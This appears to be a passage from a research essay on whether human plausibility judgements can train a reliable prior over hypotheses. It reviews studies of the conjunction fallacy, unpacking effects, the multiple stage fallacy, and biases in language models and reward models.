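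Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The chains covered the strength of causes, the bias of coins, and everyday quantities such as lifespans, film takings and the reigns of pharaohs. The priors for causes and coins looked like those that earlier studies had found in people, but the researchers compared them by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. They also checked whether the recovered prior explained GPT-4's other judgements about causes. For causes that make an effect more likely, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with those judgements, compared with 0.85 for predictions from a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72.

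In the coin task, GPT-4 saw ten flips and predicted how many of the next 100 would be heads. Its prediction set the coin's chance of heads for the next round, and the chains drifted towards coins that always land heads or always land tails. People show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't involve a prior. Suppose a model that sees seven heads in ten flips always predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips then come from a coin with a 70% chance of heads and may produce six heads or eight, so the proportion wanders from round to round. Once a round produces ten heads or none, every later round does the same.

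On average, each new proportion equals the one before it, so the chance of ending at all heads equals the starting proportion. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so roughly half would end at all heads and half at all tails. Twelve rounds are enough to show this pattern. If θ is the proportion of heads, the average of θ(1−θ), which is zero at both ends, shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to 28% of its starting value after 12. A person who only reported the proportion they saw would produce the same pattern, so the human result for coins may need the same scrutiny.

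Cui and Yu proposed starting the chains in different places and checking whether they end up in the same distribution. GPT-4o-mini failed this check on coins, and its results closely followed the formula for a model that repeats the observed proportion. Two Claude models passed, but their priors centred on fair coins and looked nothing like the human pattern. All the models passed on life expectancy. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so they did not refute its result for coins, but that result is no longer good evidence of a human-like prior. The findings on everyday quantities are better supported.

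It is also unclear whether the model in the coin experiment was giving its own opinion or predicting a participant's. The instructions, which Cui and Yu took from the original study, told it to imagine being a participant in a psychology experiment. The instructions for lifespans gave it a very different role, that of an expert at predicting future events.

GPT-4 had learned from human ratings as well as from text, so these experiments cannot show which of the two caused a bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the possible sources. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The researchers scored each model on a range of cognitive biases and compared which models scored alike. Pretraining was the main cause of the biases, and chance variation between training runs had a small effect. A learned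 prior would therefore start out with biases that did not come from the plausibility judgements used to train it.

### How ratings create and enlarge biases

Fine-tuning on enough human judgements might remove the biases a model acquired in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning this takes. The reward models in the study were trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, the format Barnes proposed for plausibility judgements. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Gemma, Google's open language model, did the same for words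 about relationships, such as "love".

The difference appeared even when the researchers trained both kinds of model on identical human choices. It narrowed with more data and closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but a gap remained after that many in models built on Qwen, another open language model. These are differences in values, not errors of reasoning, so the 100,000 figure may not apply to plausibility judgements. If it did, and each comparison of two long hypotheses took half an hour, the comparisons would take 50,000 hours of work.

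Ratings can also introduce errors that the raters do not make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. The study then compared these verdicts with those of four reward models trained on a widely used set of human preferences.

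On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The average combines two different patterns. The reward models agreed with people quite closely on list formatting. The preference for lists carried over from the training data, where people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. People in the new experiment also liked lists. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon in only 54.4% of the pairs where the other had none. Jargon in ordinary answers may go along with real expertise, so the models may have confused the two, as they may confuse length with informativeness.

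Part of the gap may also come from how the study counts choices. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to log-odds of only ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 nats. If a reward model adds 0.18 nats for jargon and two answers otherwise score the same, it will score the one with jargon higher every time. Because the study records which answer scores higher but not by how much, a slight preference appears as a constant one. In a learned prior, a preference that small would matter only among hypotheses that fit the data about equally well.

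Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, with most of the improvement in jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did, and flattery somewhat less favorably, so the correction went too far.

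### Broad tests of models' own answers

Two larger studies from 2026 cover many biases at once, though newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025; latest draft January 2026) tests twelve language models on questions that psychologists designed to expose human errors. Some questions concern beliefs, such as how to update on new information, and others concern preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. On the belief questions, larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two.

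On questions about preferences, the trend went the other way. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings teaches larger models human preferences, while more data and computation help them answer factual questions correctly.

Plausibility judgements are beliefs, so the trend suggests that better models will give less biased priors when they answer for themselves. A more capable model trained to predict people, however, should also be better at predicting their mistakes. The trend therefore gives more reason to compare the model's own opinion with its prediction of people's opinions, since a large difference would mark a judgement worth checking. The wording of the request also matters. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to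 act as a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found less encouraging results with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models answered each question with and without a detail that triggers a bias, such as an irrelevant high number before an estimate. On judgement questions, the detail moved the answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average. The order of the options had much larger effects. When the models compared two items, 30% to 66% of their choices depended on which came first, and on multiple-choice opinion questions they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, against 37% by chance. Telling the models to avoid bias helped a lot on the multiple-choice questions but slightly lowered accuracy on the judgement questions.

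Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases from inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity under instructions that encouraged a mental shortcut with its activity under instructions that discouraged it, then used the difference to steer the model away from the bias as it answered. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost almost none of its general ability, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points when the researchers corrected its judgement biases. The internal patterns for the same bias were almost unrelated in different models, so someone correcting a learned prior this way would have to find the patterns again for each new model. They would also need a way to tell whether the correction had worked. Huang and colleagues could measure this because their judgement questions came in pairs that should have received the same answer. Such a test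 can detect a plausibility judgement that shifts with an irrelevant detail, but not one that is wrong in the same way both times.

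## The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating "A and B" as more probable than "A". Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so P(A and B) can never be higher than P(A). This conjunction rule holds whether or not A and B are related. The fallacy matters for a learned prior because a hypothesis Z is a set of statements that must all be true. Adding a statement can lower the probability of Z or leave it unchanged, but people often find the whole more plausible if the new detail fits well.

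### The Linda problem and the forecasters

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She has a philosophy degree, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The two psychologists asked students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The longer statement cannot be the more probable one, but 85% chose it. They then tried several other versions of the question, with these results:

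| Task | People | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics training | 36% |

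Training in statistics helped only when the overlap between the statements was easy to see. When people ranked eight statements about Linda, including the two that overlapped, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the mistake, compared with 89% of students with no statistical background. Expertise in the subject did not help either. When physicians ranked possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, on average 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

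The version closest to judging a hypothesis involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Nobody saw both questions, and someone rating a candidate Z would usually have no shorter version to compare it with either.

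Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates do not show how common the mistake is. When they described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, also found that people's judgements about conjunctions were generally coherent more often than chance would produce, except in a setting already known to produce errors. A model trained on such judgements would probably learn that a detail makes a hypothesis more or less plausible depending on whether it fits the rest.

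### Answers that are not mistakes

Someone who picks the longer statement about Linda may not have broken the conjunction rule. They may read "bank teller", when it appears next to "feminist bank teller", as a bank teller who is not a feminist. They may also take "probable" to mean "well supported", and Linda's description supports the claim that she is a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman checked for such readings. They asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no. In another experiment, people chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was another option with an extra roll added at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one also came up. The word "probability" did not appear, yet 65% of the people playing for real money chose the longer sequence. The essay *Conjunction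 Fallacy* points out that in the forecasting study, the group that rated the suspension alone never saw the invasion, so they cannot have read the question as "suspension but no invasion".

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later experiments, by Tentori and others, that used bets or offered "A and not B" as a separate option. Error rates fell to between 10% and 50%. The paper also discusses Hertwig and Gigerenzer's suggestion that the fallacy would disappear if people estimated how many women like Linda fit each statement. In studies of this kind, the rate fell to between 20% and 40%. Misreading therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the original 85% error rate.

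Misreadings are also a problem for a learned prior, because the model is trained only on which hypothesis each person chose. If raters take "plausible" to mean "well supported", Prior(Z) will measure support, even though nobody reasoned badly. Clearer instructions could fix this, but they would help less with a real error of judgement.

### Why people make the mistake

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. When one group of students ranked the statements about her by resemblance and others ranked them by probability, the average ranks had a correlation of 0.98. People can also judge probability by how well a cause matches its effect. In one problem, 58% of people thought a randomly chosen man was more likely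 to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. The figure dropped to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age.

Costello and Watts object that people also make the mistake about imaginary aliens, for whom they have no mental picture. An explanation associated with Tentori and Crupi avoids this problem. On this account, people respond to how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail, which is known as confirmation. Suppose that 10% of women are active feminists, but 60% of women who fit Linda's description are. The description makes feminism six times more probable, and people may judge the whole statement more probable because of that increase. If so, they notice a real increase in probability but report it when asked how probable the statement is.

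Costello and Watts start instead from the idea that people's underlying beliefs are coherent. In their model, someone estimates the probability of A by recalling past cases and counting those in which A happened, but misreads each case with probability d. The average estimate is then

(1 − 2d) P(A) + d

which pulls every probability towards one half. If A is rare, most of the cases are ones without A, so misreadings add more cases than they remove. The misreadings are random, but their effect on the average does not cancel out. In the terms used for a learned prior, noise in memory produces a bias in the judgement.

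Estimates also vary around their averages, so the estimate for "A and B" will sometimes be higher than the estimate for A. If both are equally noisy, this cannot happen more than half the time. If B is always true when A is, the two probabilities are equal, so the estimates come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be higher. If "A and B" is less probable than A, its estimates centre on a lower number, so it comes out higher less often.

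The model therefore needs a further assumption to explain an error rate of 85%, and later versions allow more noise for conjunctions because they are harder to check. Suppose P(A) is 10%, P(A and B) is 8%, and the noise level d is 0.1 for A but 0.2 for the conjunction. The average estimates are then 18% for A and 24.8% for "A and B". Because the conjunction has the higher average, most people can get the order wrong even though everyone's underlying beliefs are coherent.

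Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach nearly the same result without faulty memory. They suggest that a person imagines or recalls N cases, finds that the event happens in S of them, and reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β reflects a mild prior belief that the probability could be anything. This is sensible, because nobody should conclude from a single success that success is certain. Conjunctions take more effort to check, so people draw fewer cases for them, and the prior pulls the estimate further towards one half. With β = 1, ten cases for A and four for "A and B", the probabilities in the previous example give average estimates of 16.7% and 22%. If the cases for each are separate, the conjunction gets the higher estimate 52% of the time and the lower one only 19% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

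There is fairly good evidence that people who commit the conjunction fallacy have coherent underlying beliefs. In one experiment, 83 people estimated the chances of different kinds of Irish weather and broke the conjunction rule in 49% of their answers. Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal zero. In the equal-noise model, the distortions in this sum cancel, so the average should still be zero. The observed average was 0.66 on a scale of 100. In another experiment, people whose answers were noisier by Costello and Watts's measure committed the fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57). But Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected the idea of a coherent system of beliefs disturbed by errors, and suspected "that incoherence is more than skin deep". People also have many memories of weather to draw on, but no similar store of cases to count when they judge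 a new theory of protein folding.

These explanations suggest different fixes. If people judge a hypothesis by how well it matches a mental picture, asking more people with the same picture will not help. If they report how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis instead of how probable it is, it may help to ask about the two separately. If their estimates of both statements are equally noisy, averaging enough estimates should put the statements in the right order. If their estimates of conjunctions are noisier, averaging will only make the wrong order more stable, and people would need to consider more cases before giving each estimate.

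The explanations may be incomplete. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes a study of 1,451 Americans in which a newer model predicted people's judgements better than the Bayesian sampler did. In this model, judging one event changes the state of mind in which a person judges the next.

### Tests that models cannot have memorised

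The Linda problem is a poor test for language models because they have probably seen it and its answer many times, so researchers have changed it. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) replaces Linda with Bob, a keen environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) slightly changes conjunction questions so that they do not match the training data. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) makes the puzzle trivial by stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asking whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. The paper presents the answer from OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium", in which the familiar puzzle interferes with reasoning about the new one.

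Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people on questions about the 2020 American election. Before the election, participants had estimated the chances of Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states and combinations of states. In November 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5 the same questions in 553 runs, each time giving it the age, gender, education and home state of one original participant and the original instructions to answer intuitively. People broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of their judgements about conjunctions and GPT-5 in 18.8%. In 37% of their errors, people gave the combination a higher estimate than either of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

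GPT-5's training data presumably included the result, which may have affected its estimates even though the instructions told it to answer as if it did not know who had won. Even so, the gap is large. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) had found that earlier models made errors similar to people's when judging probabilities.

When prompted to play specific people, GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy only about a third as often as they did, so a prompt alone would not imitate them faithfully. Training a model like GPT-5 on these judgements to learn a human prior would reward it for committing the fallacy more often.

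### What the error would do to a search

Suppose a detail is true in one out of five cases where the rest of Z is true. Adding it should cut the probability of Z to a fifth, a loss of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. If people instead rate the longer hypothesis as twice as plausible, its score rises by ln 2, or 0.7 nats. The error is the sum of the two, ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Ten such details would add 23 nats of error, a factor of ten billion.

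In the husky example, people found the wolf rule a thousand times more plausible than the snow rule, an advantage of 6.9 nats. Suppose the search adds a background story to the snow rule about where huskies come from, who photographs them and why the photographers prefer winter. If the story had ten details and each doubled the rating, they would raise the snow rule's score by 6.9 nats and cancel the wolf rule's advantage. They should have lowered the score by 16 nats. The photographs could not correct this error if the story didn't change the rule's predictions. The search could also embellish the wolf rule, but the result would then depend partly on which rule had the better story.

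The error also affects details that do change the predictions. A detail that cuts the probability to a fifth should be added only if it improves the fit to D by more than 1.6 nats. If the detail instead makes people double their rating, the search will add it even if it worsens the fit by up to 0.7 nats. The prior would then encourage overfitting, which a prior is supposed to help prevent.

Ten doublings in a row are a worst case. Tversky and Kahneman's problems typically added one detail, and ratings cannot keep doubling, because no probability exceeds 1. But the error can be large even when nobody commits the fallacy. If people ignore a detail that should cut the probability to a fifth, they are wrong by 1.6 nats without breaking the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman likewise called the fallacy "only a symptom" of a general tendency to overrate representative events. The forecasters'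 estimates differed by a factor of 3.4, so they were wrong by at least 1.2 nats. If Russia would have invaded Poland in one in five cases where relations broke down, the total error was 2.8 nats.

The noise accounts predict a similar problem for improbable hypotheses, and most long hypotheses are improbable. With d = 0.1, a hypothesis with a probability of 1% gets an average estimate of 10.8%, and a more detailed one with a probability of 0.2% gets 10.2%. The penalty for the extra detail therefore falls from 1.6 nats to 0.06. In Barnes's comparisons, people don't have to estimate such small probabilities, but choosing the more plausible of two hypotheses is the same task as the two-statement version of the Linda problem, which 85% of people got wrong.

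### Forcing the prior to obey the rule

One fix is to require that Prior(Z and detail) ≤ Prior(Z). Whenever the model scores the longer hypothesis higher, the system could lower that score to match the shorter one's. In the example of the detail that should cut the probability to a fifth, this removes the 0.7 nats the model wrongly added but doesn't subtract the 1.6 nats it should have. With ten such details, the scores would look coherent but still be off by 16 nats, down from 23.

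Lowering the longer hypothesis's probability seems more sensible than raising the shorter one's to match. Either change would satisfy the conjunction rule, but the added detail is what misled people, and raising the shorter hypothesis would give it an undeserved advantage over its rivals.

The system would also have to recognise which hypotheses the rule applies to. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) relates the Linda problem to how plausible people find rules that a computer has learned. The length of such a rule can be a misleading guide to its probability. "All large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves are huskies" is longer than "all large, fluffy dogs are huskies", but it covers fewer dogs, so it is at least as probable. The system would have to work out which hypothesis implies the other, and this could be very hard if the two were several pages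 long and worded differently.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found that people whose estimates were more coherent also tended to be more accurate. One explanation, from the Bayesian sampler, is that people who draw more mental samples are both more coherent and more accurate. If that is right, the finding gives little support to enforcing the conjunction rule, because correcting the scores afterwards makes them coherent without adding any samples.

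The conjunction rule is probably more useful for finding errors than for fixing them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks language models about future events in separate conversations and tests whether the answers could all come from one coherent set of probabilities. Because the events have not happened, the models cannot have memorised the outcomes. A similar test of a learned prior could find pairs of hypotheses that break the rule, and people could then judge each pair again with the shorter version next to the longer one.

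To avoid the fallacy, people would need a better way to judge conjunctions, such as counting cases. In a heart attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking first how many men were over 55 reduced this to 31%. Asking for numbers out of 100 men reduced it to 25%, and doing both reduced it to 11%. It is less clear how to use this method for a scientific theory, which has no obvious group of cases to count.

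Another option is to calculate Prior(Z and detail) as Prior(Z) × P(detail given Z). The result always obeys the rule, and the penalty for the added detail is right if people judge the second factor correctly. However, splitting a hypothesis introduces other errors.

### Payment and discussion

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement version of the Linda problem to 361 students, none studying psychology. Some worked alone, and others discussed it in pairs or threes before each gave their own answer. Some received $4 only if they were right, while the rest received $2 whatever their answer. The table shows the error rates and, in brackets, the rates that would result if anyone who found the right answer always convinced the rest of the group.

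| | Paid for answering | Paid for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% | 33.0% |
| Pairs | 48.2% (33.8%) | 13.2% (10.9%) |
| Threes | 25.6% (19.6%) | 10.4% (3.6%) |

Paying students for correct answers and letting them discuss the problem both reduced errors considerably, although groups did worse than they would have if any member with the right answer had always persuaded the others. Even students who worked alone without a reward for accuracy made fewer errors than those in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics, because people usually have something at stake and can ask others for advice.

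Part of this would transfer to a learned prior. When one hypothesis contains another, asking which is more plausible is one of the few plausibility questions with a known right answer, so a project could include such pairs in the comparisons and pay raters for getting them right. Discussion could also help, because anyone who notices that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller has an argument that should convince the others. But both remedies work best when raters see the two statements together, as the students did. Each forecaster saw only one, so three of them discussing the invasion of Poland could have agreed on 0.47% without asking how likely the suspension was by itself.

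## Judging a long hypothesis from its parts

Multiplying by the probability of each new statement, given the ones already in Z, works for a hypothesis of any length. If Z consists of the statements s₁ to sₙ, then

P(Z) = P(s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) × … × P(sₙ|s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a hypothesis Z is the product of the probabilities of its statements, each taken given the ones before it. A useful Z may contain thousands of statements, far more than anyone can weigh at once, so people will have to work from parts somehow. These factors are hard to judge because they depend on how the statements are related, which judging each statement alone leaves out. Suppose a person finds each of 1,000 statements 99% likely when reading it alone. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.00004, a penalty of 10 nats. If they are all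 true or all false together, the chance is 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 nats.

### What the question leaves unnamed

People's answers depend on wording even when they judge a single factor. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write s(A) for the support a person sees for A, meaning the strength of the evidence. If either A or B must be true, the person's probability for A is

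s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of A tends to raise s(A), and naming the parts of B tends to raise s(B), which lowers the probability of A. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes a 1997 experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky about a criminal trial. Some people judged the chance that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Others judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which covers the same outcomes, and their median answer was higher.

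The best-known demonstration is Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault trees* (1978), named after diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car won't start and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each cause. The full version had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", while two shorter versions each left out three of the named causes. The share of the missing causes should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it didn't. The figures are from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

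| Causes missing from the diagram | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 students | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 students | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, engine | 26 students | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 mechanics | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet they gave the last branch less than half of what it should have had. The right-hand column comes from people who saw the full diagram, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that people's answers were inconsistent, but not that the full diagram produced the true figures.

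Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them judged the probability of two named illnesses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half judged a list that named three more illnesses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

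Forgetting may explain this result, since the longer list could have reminded doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. But it poorly explains a second experiment, in which 52 expert physicians considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. No physician forgets that a patient might live for five years, so naming an outcome probably drew attention to it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two explanations besides forgetting for the car diagram result. One was that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. The other was that people who trust the maker of a diagram may assume it includes everything important, which would make the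 low figure for "other" partly reasonable.

Barnes's comparisons avoid part of the problem, because the neglected remainder doesn't affect how people compare two named hypotheses, but wording still does. A search could replace Christiano's claim that R0 lies between 2 and 3 with a list of four narrower ranges that together cover the same interval. The forecasts would stay the same, but people might find the list more plausible, so the search would keep it.

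Unnamed possibilities also affect the conditional forecasts. If the full diagram's figures for cars are correct, someone who forecasts with the figures from the first shortened diagram loses about 0.31 nats per breakdown on average, or 31 nats after 100 breakdowns. A true hypothesis that covers the missing causes only in general terms could therefore score worse than a slightly false one that lists them. The list improves people's forecasts, but it also gives the false parts of the hypothesis an undeserved advantage.

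Subtracting a fixed amount for every named part would not correct the error, because its size varies. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people one course a student had taken and asked them to estimate the probability that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. For all but seven people, the four probabilities added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger after a course that suited all four subjects, such as statistics, than after one that suited none of them, such as modern physics. Naming parts can even lower the probability people assign. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report earlier work in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", perhaps because they thought mainly of the examples. In their own experiments with 1,115 people, varied examples led to higher estimates than similar ones.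 For instance, people thought an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

### Statements that say the same thing

Irving uses four sentences about huskies to illustrate a different problem. The first calls a husky "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and the others make small wording changes, such as "big" for "large" or "very similar to" for "looks quite like". Suppose each sentence is 0.9 likely. Since they are nearly always true or false together, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Someone who treated them as independent would multiply the four probabilities and get 0.66. A fifth sentence, that tomatoes are usually red, is almost independent of the others. If it is also 0.9 likely, adding it should lower the joint probability to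 about 0.81, but multiplying all five gives 0.59.

People would notice four rewordings of a claim in a row, but in a long text, definitions, examples and consequences that partly repeat each other can be pages apart, which makes the overlap much harder to see. Missing it causes the largest errors for the best theories, which derive many statements from a few principles. Suppose one principle has a probability of 0.9 and implies 1,000 other statements. The whole set also has a probability of 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 nats. A person who doesn't notice the connection, and gives each of the 1,000 statements an independent probability of 0.9, penalizes the theory by 105 nats, as if it were a collection of 1,000 unrelated facts. Treating statements as independent therefore removes the advantage that a unified theory should have over a list of facts.

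Assuming that the parts are independent can also hide a contradiction between them. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and higher minimum wages make sense only if supply responds weakly. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely could give each policy up to a 50% chance of making sense. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance that both make sense, but if Cowen is right about the economics, the true chance is zero.

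### Chains of steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses this as its main example of how multiplying the probabilities of many stages produces an estimate that is too low.

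Trump's victory does not prove that 2% was too low in August, as Arbital concedes. The 25% is better evidence of a mistake. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, and should have raised his chances of passing the rest. People may know that they should do this and still raise the chances too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. Silver also counted a contested convention as a necessary stage, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. A learned prior is less prone to counting unnecessary stages, because Z does assert all of its statements.

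If people give each of ten steps a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.11. If each step is really 0.95 likely once the earlier ones have happened, the answer should be 0.60. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the fallacy in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, recommends never reasoning this way. One of his targets was a published estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. People who worked through the possible problems one by one reached odds of success between 1:4 and 1:435, so the method can also be very noisy.

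Defenders of the method correctly reply that, by the chain rule, multiplying the right conditional probabilities gives the right answer, and that a claim that needs ten doubtful things to be true deserves a low probability. "Fallacy" is therefore a misleading name for the problem, which is that the factors are hard to estimate. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the more defensible claim that the method gives systematically low answers in practice.

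Yudkowsky's claim that people set the factors too low is less certain than he suggests. People may avoid probabilities near 1, but experiments have also found them giving such probabilities too readily. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. If someone is 99% sure of each of ten independent statements, the product is 0.90, but if each is only 73% likely, it should be 0.04. A product of many judgements can therefore be much too high if people are too confident about each statement, or much too low if they are too cautious about the later ones.

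In the Linda problem, people commit the conjunction fallacy by judging a hypothesis more probable because of details that should make it less probable. The chain rule prevents this by lowering the probability for every uncertain detail, but it lowers it too much if people's estimates for the details are too cautious. A statement that is 0.95 likely given the rest should lower the hypothesis's log probability by 0.05 nats. If people say 0.8, it falls by 0.22, and over 1,000 such statements the excess penalty is 172 nats. The search would then favour short, vague hypotheses over long, accurate ones. If each observation gave 0.05 nats of evidence for the long hypothesis, it would take about 3,400 observations to make up the difference. Where the data don't distinguish the hypotheses, no number of observations would be enough.

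A search could also benefit from both errors at once, because a hypothesis's total would depend on how its details were divided into sentences. The search could put ten fitting details into a single sentence, which people would judge as a whole and overrate, while a rival hypothesis that listed its details separately would be penalized for each one.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many ways for something to happen can inflate our estimate of its probability, just as listing many necessary steps can shrink it. Suppose there are ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 18%. If people find it hard to go below 10% for any of them and give each one 10%, their answer becomes 65%.

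### Whether small judgements can determine P(Z)

All these errors would matter less if P(Z) could be reliably calculated from questions small enough for a person to answer well. The n-way assumption is Irving's name for the hope that, for some manageable number n, the probabilities of all groups of n statements are enough to calculate P(Z). With n = 2, people would judge only pairs, which works for the huskies and tomatoes. Each rewording is almost certain given the one before it, and the tomato sentence is 0.9 likely given any of them, so multiplying along the list gives 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.81.

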